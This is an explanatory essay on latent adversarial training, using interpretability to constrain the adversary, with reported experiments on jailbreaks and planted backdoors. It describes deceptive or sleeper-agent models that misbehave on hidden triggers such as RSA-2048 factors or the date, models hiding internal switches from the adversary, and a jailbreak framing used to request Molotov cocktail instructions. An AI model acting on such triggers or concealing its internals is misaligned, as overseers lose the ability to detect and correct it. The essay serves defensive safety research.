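# Using interpretability to limit what a latent adversary may do to a model

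## Adversarial training inside a model, and why its perturbations can be unrealistic

Latent adversarial training aims to make a neural network behave well in situations its developers did not foresee. A search procedure alters the numbers that the network computes partway through its work until the network misbehaves. Further training then adjusts the network until it behaves well despite the alteration. Researchers usually limit the size of the alteration, because a large enough one will break any network. They could instead use interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, to restrict the search to directions that stand for something the network computes. The resulting alterations might be more like the effects of real inputs, but they might also miss every failure that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

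### From inputs to activations

Ordinary adversarial training, the parent method, works on inputs. Write x for an input, y for the output the developer wants, θ for the network's weights, and Loss for a number that rises as the actual output gets worse. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the standard version as two nested problems, summed over the training examples:

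min over θ of [ max over δ of Loss(model(x + δ), y) ], where the length of δ is at most ε

Adversarial training alternates between an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem is to find the change δ that most harms the current network's performance, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that this change does less harm. The "adversary" is only the inner search, typically a few steps of gradient ascent. With images, δ is a faint change to the pixels. Gradient ascent is harder to apply to text because words are discrete, so the adversary for text is sometimes a person.

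In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler describes an adversarial training project at Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment lab. His team used a language model to continue fan fiction and a classifier meant to block any continuation in which someone was newly injured. Contractors wrote and rewrote violent passages until the classifier let them through, and the team then trained it on the passages it had missed. The classifier became harder to fool with the kinds of attack it had trained on, but Ziegler thought other attacks probably still worked. The adversarial training did not measurably improve the classifier's reliability on ordinary text.

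Contractors would miss some failures no matter how many of them searched. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest, which nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. Checking a proposed factorisation takes one multiplication, but nobody is able to produce one. An adversary that has to supply the input therefore can't find this failure, even if it knows what the trigger is. Yet someone may publish the factors one day, and a deployed model could then read them. Hubinger points out that the same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to construct. One early proposal let the adversary describe such an input without writing it out (a "pseudo-input"). Another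 let it perturb the model's internals directly.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. The residual stream is the running vector at one token position, to which each layer adds its output. In Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the models Casper and colleagues used, this vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

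Now cut the stack at some layer. Call everything before the cut f, so that f(x) is the activation for input x, and everything after it g, so that g(f(x)) is the output. Latent adversarial training perturbs the vector at the cut:

min over θ of [ max over δ in S of Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The search for the perturbation δ is now a latent adversary, where "latent" means internal to the model. The adversary chooses δ from a set called the search space, S, and nearly all disagreements about realism are about which perturbations S should include.

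Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, observes that a model that behaves badly when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must contain something like a switch, some part of its activations that records whether the factors have appeared. A latent adversary can therefore trigger the bad behaviour without the factors, by finding the switch and flipping it while the model reads a harmless prompt. Training can then weaken the link between the switch and the behaviour.

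Casper and colleagues want models that hold up on inputs the developers failed to anticipate, and they use δ to stand in for the effect of those inputs at layer f. It therefore matters whether δ resembles an effect that such inputs would have. Any δ would be acceptable if the threat were an attacker who tampers with the residual stream directly, but nobody expects a real attacker to do that, and the paper says explicitly that resisting internal tampering is not the goal.

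### Ways to draw the set S

The simplest limit on the adversary is a norm ball, which allows every δ up to a given Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), whatever its direction. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical recipe, which runs for 500 training steps, perturbs the residual stream at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24, and caps the length of δ at 6.0. The adversary takes 16 small gradient steps, and the procedure moves δ back to the ball's surface whenever a step takes it outside. Each prompt comes with a harmless answer and a harmful one, and the adversary targets the harmful one by choosing δ to lower its loss while raising the loss on the harmless one. It is unclear what a length of 6.0 means, and Casper and colleagues found the size of their own limits hard to interpret or to choose in a principled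 way.

A probe direction constrains the adversary far more than the norm ball does. It is a direction in activation space that tracks a concept, and researchers find it from labelled examples. The simplest method is a difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on examples that lack a property from the average on examples that have it. For example, applying this to a few hundred French sentences and their English translations gives a direction d that roughly tracks "this text is French". If S contains only multiples αd, with the size of α capped, the adversary chooses one number instead of the 4,096 it chose in the norm ball, and it can only push the model's state towards French or away from it.

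A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers many such directions at once, without labels. It is a small separate network trained on a model's activations, and it has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of non-negative strengths z₁, z₂, …, usually many more of them than h has numbers. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

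The vectors d₁, d₂, … are the dictionary, and c is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many strengths above zero, so each activation uses only a few dictionary entries, which is what "sparse" refers to. A feature is one dictionary direction together with how strongly it is active. For a sentence about rain in Paris, the active features might include one for French cities and one for weather. An adversary confined to features can change only the strengths, so its δ is a weighted sum of dictionary directions. The reconstruction is never exact, and the adversary cannot alter the reconstruction error, the difference between h and its reconstruction, because no feature describes it.

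A circuit is a set of connected model components that researchers have shown to carry out a particular computation. A well-known example is a group of attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) that completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An adversary confined to a circuit may change only the outputs of that circuit's components.

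### Two ways to be unrealistic

The realism problem is the worry that no plausible input would produce the perturbed activation f(x) + δ, so training on it is wasted or harmful. It comes in two forms.

In the first case, no input produces the perturbed state. Casper and colleagues note that the map from one layer to the next generally doesn't reach every point of the space it maps into, so no real input can produce some latent states. Taken literally, this test would rule out nearly every perturbation, however tiny, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible inputs, and f sends them to a finite number of points. A looser, more workable test is whether some input produces a state that g would process in the same way.

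A state can fail this looser test even if each of its coordinates looks ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a two-line proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r, and a new state combines the first coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a state at its top. Both values occur in natural states, but the new state lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

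They also built a network small enough to check by hand, which shows what g may do with such a state. An activation of four numbers feeds three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network's output is class A when the three units' outputs add up to more than zero. Two natural activations belong to class A and two to class B, and the difference between the two class means is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

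| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first: [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second: [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first: [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, plus the difference of means | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, plus the difference of means | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

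Adding the difference of means turns both class-B states into class A. For the second state, the change acts through unit 1, which a natural class-A state also uses. For the first, it acts entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. If an adversary chose that perturbation, training would target a unit that never fires in use. So a direction taken from labelled data, applied at the same length, can be realistic from one starting point and unrealistic from another. Staying between real states doesn't guarantee a realistic result either. The midpoint of the two class-A activations, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], gives a total of zero, and the network doesn't put it in class A.

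Grant and colleagues call a part like unit 3 a hidden pathway. They call a departure from the natural states "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway and "harmless" when the later layers ignore it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) argues that measuring how far a state lies from the natural ones can't separate the two kinds, since distance detects both alike. Both papers are about experiments on models, where the danger is a false conclusion about how the model works. The distinction probably matters more in training, because a search that maximises loss gains nothing from a departure that later layers ignore. When the search leaves the natural states, it will therefore tend to move in a direction that changes the output.

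The second form of the problem concerns states that some input does produce, though that input would never turn up in use. For example, four thousand semicolons in a row produce a genuine activation. Hubinger argues that a yes-or-no rule on what the adversary may propose is probably the wrong tool, because developers care more about situations that are likelier in deployment. He instead weights each proposal by its probability. How likely a situation is depends on who uses the model. Casper and colleagues list unintelligible text among the known forms of jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, so gibberish is a realistic input for a public chatbot with hostile users but not for a program that sorts a company's invoices. An input that nobody can currently write, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048, may still well occur one day.

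A perturbation can be useful even if it puts the model in an impossible state. When the adversary flips Jermyn's switch during a harmless prompt, the model's activations indicate that the factors have appeared, while the rest of its state reflects a text without them. Quite possibly no input produces that combination. The perturbation is still valuable because a real trigger would follow the same path from the switch to the bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues go further and say the method is promising precisely because it allows such states, since a search limited to inputs developers can produce is the one that missed the failure in the first place. A perturbation therefore needs to set off the same faulty computation in g that some real input would set off, which is a weaker requirement than being a possible state but much harder to check.

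### What a badly chosen set costs

If S is too wide, the adversary can succeed without finding a real flaw in the model. Jermyn gives the example of a language model that should never output the word "kill". An adversary that can change the final layer's activations without limit can always push them towards the tokens that spell the word, however the earlier layers are trained. With a less extreme S, the model may learn to resist, but it uses capacity and training steps on states that never arise, and the changes to its weights can damage its ordinary behaviour. This problem is worse in high dimensions. Suppose natural activations varied mainly along 100 of the 4,096 directions in a residual stream. A random δ would have, on average, about 2.4 per cent of its squared length along those 100. The adversary doesn't choose δ at random, but a norm ball limits every direction equally, so it gives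 the adversary no reason to prefer those 100.

If S is too narrow, real failures lie outside it. A reader's comment under Jermyn's post gives an example using RSA-2048. Suppose one activation is very large when the model has seen the factors and very small otherwise. A cap on the change to each activation then stops the adversary from directly changing this one from small to large. The adversary has to find many small changes further upstream that add up to the same effect, and that might be as hard as factoring the number. An S made of probe directions or features can also miss this failure, because the change that triggers it may not lie along any direction in the set.

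Coverage is the share of important failures that the adversary can reach within S. Realism is roughly like precision in a search engine, the share of results that are relevant, and coverage is roughly like recall, the share of relevant pages that are returned. Enlarging a norm ball increases coverage but reduces realism, and shrinking it does the reverse. Jermyn expects an overpowered adversary to be easy to notice, because the model keeps doing badly however long it trains. An adversary with too little room is harder to notice, because the loss falls and the model seems robust, as would also happen if training had succeeded.

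Interpretable search spaces are an attempt to change the shape of S as well as its size. If S is limited to a few directions that real inputs use, it could contain fewer impossible states than a norm ball and still allow larger perturbations along those directions. These could be large enough to trigger changes in the model's behavior that perturbations within a small norm ball would not.

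## Early proposals for constraining a relaxed adversary, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 Paul Christiano listed several ways to make an adversary's job easier, including letting it control part of a model's internal computation as well as the input. He added the condition that the adversary should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, without being so powerful that it could trivially cause a catastrophe in any model. Over the next four years Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn each suggested ways to meet that condition. They worked from thought experiments, and none of them reported training a model with such an adversary.

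### Pseudo-inputs

Christiano wanted a model that always behaves "acceptably". He chose this standard so that people could be happy with a model that always met it and did well on average, and so that insisting on it wouldn't make a hard training problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. He worried most about failures in which a system stays competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended.

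Searching for such failures one input at a time gives diminishing returns. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching then finds about two dozen failures, and searching a thousand times longer finds only ten more. A deployed model receives far more varied inputs than any training run includes, so it will fail in ways that the search missed.

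Pseudo-inputs shorten the search. The adversary proposes a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges how the model would behave on an input of that kind. As *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* reports them, Christiano had two requirements for a good set of pseudo-inputs:

1. It is still easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
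2. It is easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exist.

Because of the first requirement, "an input that contains X" is a legitimate pseudo-input and "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone" isn't. Describing only what the input contains leaves the model's response open, so a good model can pass. The description of the distribution selects inputs by the response they cause, so an overseer who evaluates the model's behavior on them will get a bad answer for every model, and no amount of training will improve it.

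A description of the form "an input that contains X" is permitted only if someone can specify X without referring to what the model does with it. "An input that contains an argument which would persuade the model to do harm" has the right form but fails this test, because it defines the argument by its effect on the model.

An empty set of pseudo-inputs would meet the literal wording of both requirements, since the model would pass and the adversary would have nothing to find. So there must be an unstated assumption that the set covers the real failures, which is the other half of Christiano's 2018 condition.

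Relaxing the adversary can also make a model easier to verify. Checking every input would prove that none causes a failure, but there are exponentially many inputs. Christiano observed that giving the adversary more kinds of attack can shorten the proof. Suppose a network reads a number x between 0 and 1, computes two internal numbers, a = x and b = 1 − x, and misbehaves if a + b exceeds some threshold. A relaxed adversary may choose a and b separately, each between 0 and 1, so their sum can reach 2 but no higher. If the threshold is 3, this bound proves that the network is safe on every input. If the threshold is 1.5, the network is still safe, because a + b equals 1 on every real input, but the relaxed adversary wins by choosing values of a and b that no input can produce.

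### Weighting descriptions by their probability

Hubinger doubted that anyone could draw a natural boundary around the allowed descriptions. His probability weighting needs no such boundary, because it allows almost any description and multiplies by the chance that the description comes true.

Write α for a pseudo-input, treated as a statement that is true of some inputs and false of others, so that α(x) means "x fits the description". Write C(M, x) for "model M behaves unacceptably on input x". With x drawn from the inputs the model will meet in deployment, the penalty on the model is

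L(M) = max over α of [ P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) given α(x)) ]

An overseer estimates the probability that an input fits the description α, and the probability that the model M misbehaves on an input that fits. The adversary chooses α to make the product of these probabilities large, and training changes M to make it small. The product is the chance that an input fits α and M misbehaves on it, so with accurate estimates it never exceeds M's total chance of misbehaviour.

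Some invented numbers show how this works for a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 and is also erratic on long runs of semicolons:

| Description of the input | Chance that an input fits | Chance of misbehaviour if it fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Is thousands of semicolons | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 |
| Would make the model misbehave | about 0.0009 | 1 | about 0.0009 |

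The semicolons hardly matter, because almost nobody will send them. The last row is the kind of description that Christiano had to forbid, but it does no harm here. If training cuts the model's chance of misbehaving on the factors from 0.9 to 0.001, the product in the first row drops to 0.000001. The product in the last row drops to about 0.0000015, because hardly any inputs would now make the model misbehave. A good model can pass even when the adversary uses the circular description, since the penalty depends on how often such inputs turn up as well as on what happens when they do.

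Christiano had called implementing a good adversary the most fundamental obstruction, but Hubinger's penalty moves most of the difficulty to estimating the probabilities. The adversary can simply propose "an input on which the model is unacceptable", and would get the same score for proposing "any input at all". Hubinger therefore asks whether the adversary is needed, and gives two reasons to keep it. Designers can require it to make its proposals in a form that is easy to check, and its success rate provides an extra training signal.

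To make these estimates, an overseer needs a good picture of deployment, and in Hubinger's scheme it relies on the model for help. But a deceptive model needs that same knowledge of how deployment differs from training to choose when to misbehave. Deployment also isn't fixed in advance, because people will use a model differently depending on how training turned out.

A similar weighting could apply to activations. The adversary would choose a perturbation δ to maximise the probability that something like δ occurs, multiplied by the probability that the model then misbehaves. A norm ball is a very crude version of this weighting, since it gives every short δ a weight of one and every long δ a weight of zero. A statistical model fitted to real activations would be less crude.

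### Why Hubinger concluded that transparency is the core problem

The two probabilities in the penalty are hard to estimate for different reasons. Anyone who follows mathematics can roughly guess how likely the factors of RSA-2048 are to appear in a model's input over the next few years. Estimating how the model would respond to them is harder, because nobody knows the factors and a developer therefore cannot test the model on them, as they could with semicolons.

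A long record of good behaviour doesn't help either. Hubinger considers a simpler case, in which a model misbehaves at random with the same unknown probability on every step. If every value of that probability is equally likely at the outset, and n training steps pass without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in m steps of deployment is m / (n + m + 1). After a million clean training steps, that chance is about 1 per cent for ten thousand steps of deployment and about 91 per cent for ten million. Even the 1 per cent figure assumes that deployment steps are like training steps. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors breaks that assumption, so its million clean steps are no evidence about what it will do then.

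Hubinger mentions the date as another trigger with the same structure, since a model trained on web text could use it to guess whether training is over. He also considers conditions that nobody knows to be satisfiable, such as a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. These are even harder for the adversary than the factors of RSA-2048, which it can at least prove exist because mathematicians know that the number isn't prime.

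So the overseer has to find out what the model would do by looking inside it. In Hubinger's scheme the overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, which in the simplest case means a person who can consult the model while answering. This raises an obvious worry, that a bad model will give its own overseer bad advice. Hubinger's suggested remedy is to use an earlier version of the model that people still trust. Supposing that this works, four conditions remain:

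- When the overseer thinks misbehaviour is very unlikely, it really is very unlikely.
- For any bad model, some description exists that would convince the overseer that the model is bad.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find a good model that the overseer is confident is good.

Hubinger thinks the last condition is the most critical, and the numbers in the table show why. Suppose the overseer accepts a model only if the product is below one in a million, and the chance that the factors appear is one in a thousand. The overseer then has to be at least 99.9 per cent sure that the model would behave well on an input nobody has seen. An overseer who can't read the model's internals might put the chance of misbehaviour at 50 per cent, which makes the product 0.0005. That is high enough for the overseer to reject a bad model, so doubt alone largely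 satisfies the second condition, but the overseer would also reject every good model. Only evidence about what happens inside the model can separate the two, and Hubinger says the approach has little chance of working without some way to get it.

He wants such evidence to show the overseer which facts the model uses, which factors most affect its decisions, what objective it pursues if it is searching for plans, and broadly what it would do in situations that nobody can construct. He expects this to take a mix of inspecting finished models, rewarding transparency during training and choosing architectures that are easier to read. At one point he says the overseer should know more about the model than the model itself does, which was far beyond what any interpretability tool made possible in 2019.

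Christiano argued that the task might be easier than it sounds. Training is the only thing that makes a model competent, so a part that never does anything during training can't have become competent. A model that skilfully pursues the wrong goal must therefore be using machinery that also runs during training, under different conditions. In the RSA-2048 case, the model would plan its misbehaviour with the same abilities it uses for ordinary work, and it would already be checking its inputs for the factors. Researchers could study both the planning and the checking on ordinary data. Christiano warned that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong. One gap is that the check never finds the factors during training, so a dictionary of features learned from ordinary activations might have no feature for their presence.

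### Jermyn's Surgeon

Latent adversarial training needs much less from interpretability than Hubinger's overseer does. If a developer can put a model into the state it would be in after reading the factors, they can run the remaining layers to see what it would do next instead of estimating it. *Latent Adversarial Training* bases a training method on this idea. Jermyn calls the model being trained the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon.

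The Surgeon receives the Agent's activations and intended output, then chooses an edit, such as adding 5 to one neuron. The weight update that follows treats the edit as a constant.

The Surgeon could follow the gradient of the loss, or propose random edits and keep the ones that do damage. Jermyn would like it to be something like a fuzzer that can also write to the memory of the software it tests. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software many odd inputs until it crashes. He wants to keep the Surgeon simple because a large neural network in that role might have goals of its own, and could use its edits to train the Agent to serve it and to deceive people.

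If its edits are unlimited, the Surgeon always wins, because it can edit the final layer to produce a forbidden word such as "kill". Such an edit is the activation-level equivalent of the description that Christiano ruled out, because it specifies the bad output directly and leaves the Agent nothing to decide.

Jermyn proposes three limits on the Surgeon. It can't change activations in the last few layers. In any other layer, it can change only a fraction of the activations, perhaps 10 per cent, since otherwise it could replace the Agent's whole state. Each change also has a maximum size. The ban on late layers leaves a blind spot, which Jermyn thinks interpretability tools could check, provided it stays at a few layers as models grow. He expects developers to find suitable values by experimenting on small models, and to loosen the limits as the Agent becomes more robust.

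In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, 10 per cent is about 410. If the Surgeon adds 5 to each of those, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 101. Whether that is large depends on the normal size of the model's activations, which none of the three limits accounts for.

### Caps, budgets and prices

The most specific objection in the comments was that capping the size of each change can prevent the Surgeon from flipping the RSA-2048 switch directly. The reader who raised this suggested limiting the L1 norm of the whole edit, meaning the sum of the absolute sizes of its changes, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. The reader also mentioned using Euclidean length (the L2 norm) instead, or counting changes to later layers more heavily toward the limit.

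Suppose flipping the switch requires changing one activation by 40. A cap of 5 per activation prevents this, but an L1 or L2 budget of 50 allows it. The Surgeon could instead use the L1 budget to change 50 activations by 1 each, or the L2 budget to change 2,500 by 1 each, which is more than half of the residual stream. The L1 budget therefore comes much closer to what Jermyn wanted from sparse edits.

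It works well only if the switch is a single activation. Suppose instead that the model records "the factors are here" along a direction spread evenly over all 4,096 activations. Moving 40 units in that direction changes each activation by 0.625. The L2 norm of the edit is still 40, but its L1 norm is 2,560, and it also breaks the 10 per cent rule. Limits of this kind favour edits that change few neurons, but changing a single thing the model represents can mean changing many neurons. Probe directions and sparse-autoencoder features are attempts to describe edits in terms that better match what the model represents.

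Jermyn accepted the objection and gave two replies. One was to derive the cap from the Agent's weights. If inputs and weights are all around 1 in size, and the network has d layers of N neurons, no activation should get much larger than Nᵈ, since each layer can multiply its input by N at most. No input could produce an edit larger than that. This answers the objection, because any value the switch takes when the factors appear must lie under the cap. But the cap is far too loose to restrict anything else. For 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, it has 116 digits. Jermyn gives a tighter bound, the product over layers of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. If that factor were 1.5 in every layer, the product over 32 layers would still be about 430,000.

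His other reply was to replace the hard limit with a penalty on the Surgeon's edits. The Surgeon would weigh the damage it does against a penalty that reflects the size of its biggest edit, whether it is rewriting a whole layer, and anything else that turns out to matter. This resembles Hubinger's move from a boundary to a weighting. Maximising a product of two probabilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so subtracting a penalty for edits is like adding the logarithm of their probability. Penalising squared length amounts to assuming that perturbations follow a normal distribution centred on zero and equally wide in every direction. Real differences between activations are distributed very differently, so a penalty based on size alone shares the norm ball's flaw of treating all directions alike.

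### Whether training would hide the switch

Other commenters asked whether the Agent might escape the Surgeon without becoming safe. One suggested that training would push the Agent to encrypt its internals, since hiding a switch from the Surgeon lowers the loss as much as removing it. Another thought this unlikely, because a model would need to know its own activations and be able to manipulate them. That is a reasonable answer to the idea that a model might hide things on purpose, but gradient descent could produce the same result without any intention on the model's part. Holding the Surgeon's edit constant during the update removes the most direct pressure of this kind, because the update then doesn't favor changes that make edits harder to find, though training can still settle on weights in which the Surgeon happens to find nothing.

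Jermyn agreed that the pressure exists, but hoped that training would reach real robustness more easily than encryption. The first commenter replied that "encrypted" might only have to mean slightly beyond what this particular Surgeon can find. Jermyn granted that this could happen too, but thought developers could always make the Surgeon stronger. He thought the harder problem was keeping it weak enough for a good Agent to beat. The commenter doubted that a Surgeon small enough for people to understand could be made so strong. Nobody in the thread had evidence to settle the disagreement.

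A related worry was that deception might appear suddenly. The method works best if a model is slightly deceptive before it is very deceptive, because small edits can then expose the tendency early. Jermyn acknowledged that he was assuming this. He guessed that early deception would look like a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour, and that the Surgeon could find the switch before it became well hidden. He thought latent adversarial training would come too late for a model that was already robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use it from the start of training.

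## An adversary limited by size or by activation statistics

Most researchers who have trained against a latent adversary limited only the length of its perturbations. This has worked better than the realism problem would suggest, so an interpretable search space has a fairly strong baseline to beat. Developers can also use statistics of ordinary activations to reshape the norm ball, without knowing what any direction means.

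### Pushing a model away from good behaviour

Casper and colleagues tested an untargeted adversary, which raises the loss on a good output without aiming at any particular bad one. They first planted backdoors in their models, so that certain triggers set off a chosen response. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean data while the adversary perturbed the activations. For comparison, they also trained with random perturbations of the activations and with adversarial perturbations of the input (for text, the word embeddings).

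On an image classifier, the latent adversary improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy 68 per cent more than the input adversary, both for unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch of pixels. On the injury-detection data from Redwood's project, its advantage was only about 1 per cent. With Llama-2-7B-chat, each backdoor was a keyword followed by a memorised nonsense sentence. The latent adversary removed the same backdoors better than the embedding adversary with one fine-tuning dataset and worse with another. In some runs, all three kinds of perturbation left a backdoor more entrenched.

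Casper and colleagues already imposed a crude realism limit by clipping the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant regions. Clipping removes extreme values, but it can't guarantee that the resulting state is natural, as Grant and colleagues' disc example shows.

### Aiming at harmful behaviour

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. In their jailbreak experiments, which pair each prompt with a harmful and a harmless answer, the adversary looks for a δ that minimises

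−log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(harmless answer))

where both probabilities come from the perturbed model. The model then trains on the same expression with the two answers swapped, while δ stays in place. A second loss, on ordinary requests without any perturbation, protects its general abilities.

The adversary perturbs the residual stream at four layers spread through the network, such as layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama-2's 32. It finds the perturbations by projected gradient descent within a norm ball. Each layer has its own limit on the perturbation's norm, which the researchers chose by trying a range of values. The adversary perturbs only the prompt's token positions, because it and the model train on different answers.

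This procedure doesn't require the perturbed activations to be realistic, and perturbing several layers can make them less so. In an unperturbed model, the activations at layer 8 determine those at layer 16. An adversary that edits both can create a pair of states that never occur together, even if each occurs separately. The edits can also accumulate. If the layers in between passed every edit on unchanged, four edits of length ε could add up to a shift of length 4ε.

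The results for jailbreaks were nevertheless good. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-instruct. Refusal training fine-tunes the model towards harmless answers and away from harmful ones. The last column adds adversaries in both the word embeddings and the later layers.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With adversaries added |
|---|---|---|---|
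| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimised suffix (greedy coordinate gradient) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus a suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of the latent adversary, because Sheshadri and colleagues added the embedding adversary at the same time. On Llama-2, where they also tried the embedding adversary alone, adding the latent one gave the best average robustness. On all but one measure, the combination matched or beat a method that trains on optimised suffixes, and it needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The training lowered Llama-3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.9 to 61.3 per cent. The researchers could still jailbreak the Llama-3 model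 with handwritten prompts. In one successful prompt, they mentioned a school history lesson, asked about the history of Molotov cocktails and then asked how to make one.

An untargeted version was about as robust as the targeted one, or slightly less so, in most tests, but it was much less robust when the attacker wrote the start of the answer or optimised a suffix.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

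The backdoor experiment comes closest to the problem that motivated latent adversarial training. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that another team had trained to answer harmful requests whenever a secret string appeared in the prompt. Their baseline defence was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers. They then added a latent adversary at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 that pushed the model towards the harmful answer. Neither method used the secret string. A separate reward model scored how safe the answers were, with higher scores for safer ones. Three of the five backdoors gave these average scores:

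| Secret string | Original, string present | Baseline defence, string present | Latent adversary added, string present | Latent adversary added, string absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The baseline defence did little to weaken the ILoveAppleJuice backdoor, and it strengthened the backdoor for a fourth string, CalatheaOrnata. Adding the latent adversary improved the defence in every case. But the last two columns still differ, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice, so the string continued to affect the answers.

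This result counts against the view that perturbations have to be realistic. The adversary had no information about the trigger string, and nothing pushed it toward activations that the string would produce. It searched a norm ball for any perturbation that produced harmful answers, and training against those perturbations still carried over to the trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a model behaves badly only when a hidden condition is met, and ordinary safety training doesn't remove that behaviour. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, the backdoors all came from one project, and the defenders knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like.

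### Why unrealistic perturbations may still help

One explanation is that the norm ball contains realistic perturbations as well as unrealistic ones. Suppose the secret string shifts the activations by some δ*. If δ* lies in the ball and the model resists everything in the ball, it also resists δ*. Training on the unrealistic perturbations then takes extra effort and reduces general ability somewhat, but it doesn't prevent the defence from working. This argument holds only if the ball is large enough to contain δ* and the search finds the important failures. Projected gradient descent finds only one perturbation at a time for each prompt, so it can't establish that the model resists all of them. The developer also has to choose the size of the ball, and can't do so by testing the model on the trigger if the trigger is unknown.

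Another explanation, from Jermyn, is that an unrealistic perturbation and a real trigger can cause bad behaviour through the same mechanism. The backdoored models could already write harmful answers, and the trigger string mainly had to stop them from refusing. Many perturbations could do that, and training against some of them could make refusal harder to disable by any method. An adversary that only removes the refusal direction would target this weakness much more directly.

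This would also help to explain why Casper and colleagues had mixed results with keywords that triggered memorised nonsense. An untargeted adversary that raises the loss on good text is not especially likely to reach the computation that produces one odd sentence. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the adversary targeted roughly the behaviour that the backdoor produced. This narrowed the search to perturbations with that effect, providing some of the guidance that a probe direction or a feature would. The two experiments differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

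Some evidence also suggests that realism helps. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment with a red team's approximate reconstructions of the secret strings added to the training prompts, so the adversary started from activations closer to those of the real failure. For four of the backdoors, the score with the true string present rose by a further 0.5 to 1.1 points. This experiment made the prompts more realistic but left the norm ball unchanged, so it doesn't show how much a better search space would add.

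A third set of experiments gives a reason to doubt that the training removes the underlying ability. The researchers used several methods to make a model forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The original model answered 62.5 per cent of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Training it to do badly on relevant documents reduced this to 37.4 per cent, and adding a latent adversary that tried to recover the knowledge reduced it to 26.9 per cent. They then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples. The model trained without the adversary returned to 63.0 per cent, and the one trained with it returned to 55.4 per cent. On average across methods and subjects, this retraining recovered 74.7 per cent of the lost performance in models trained without a latent adversary and 59.9 per cent in those trained with one.

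Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, the hypothesis that latent adversarial training removes the mechanism behind bad behaviour. The relearning figures suggest that much of it remains. The training may partly work by changing how the model encodes refusal.

### Whitening the norm ball

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested a limit that follows the shape of the data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a sample of activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction and which numbers vary together. The adversary chooses a vector u, and the procedure converts it into a perturbation:

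δ = Σ^(1/2) u, where the length of u is at most ε

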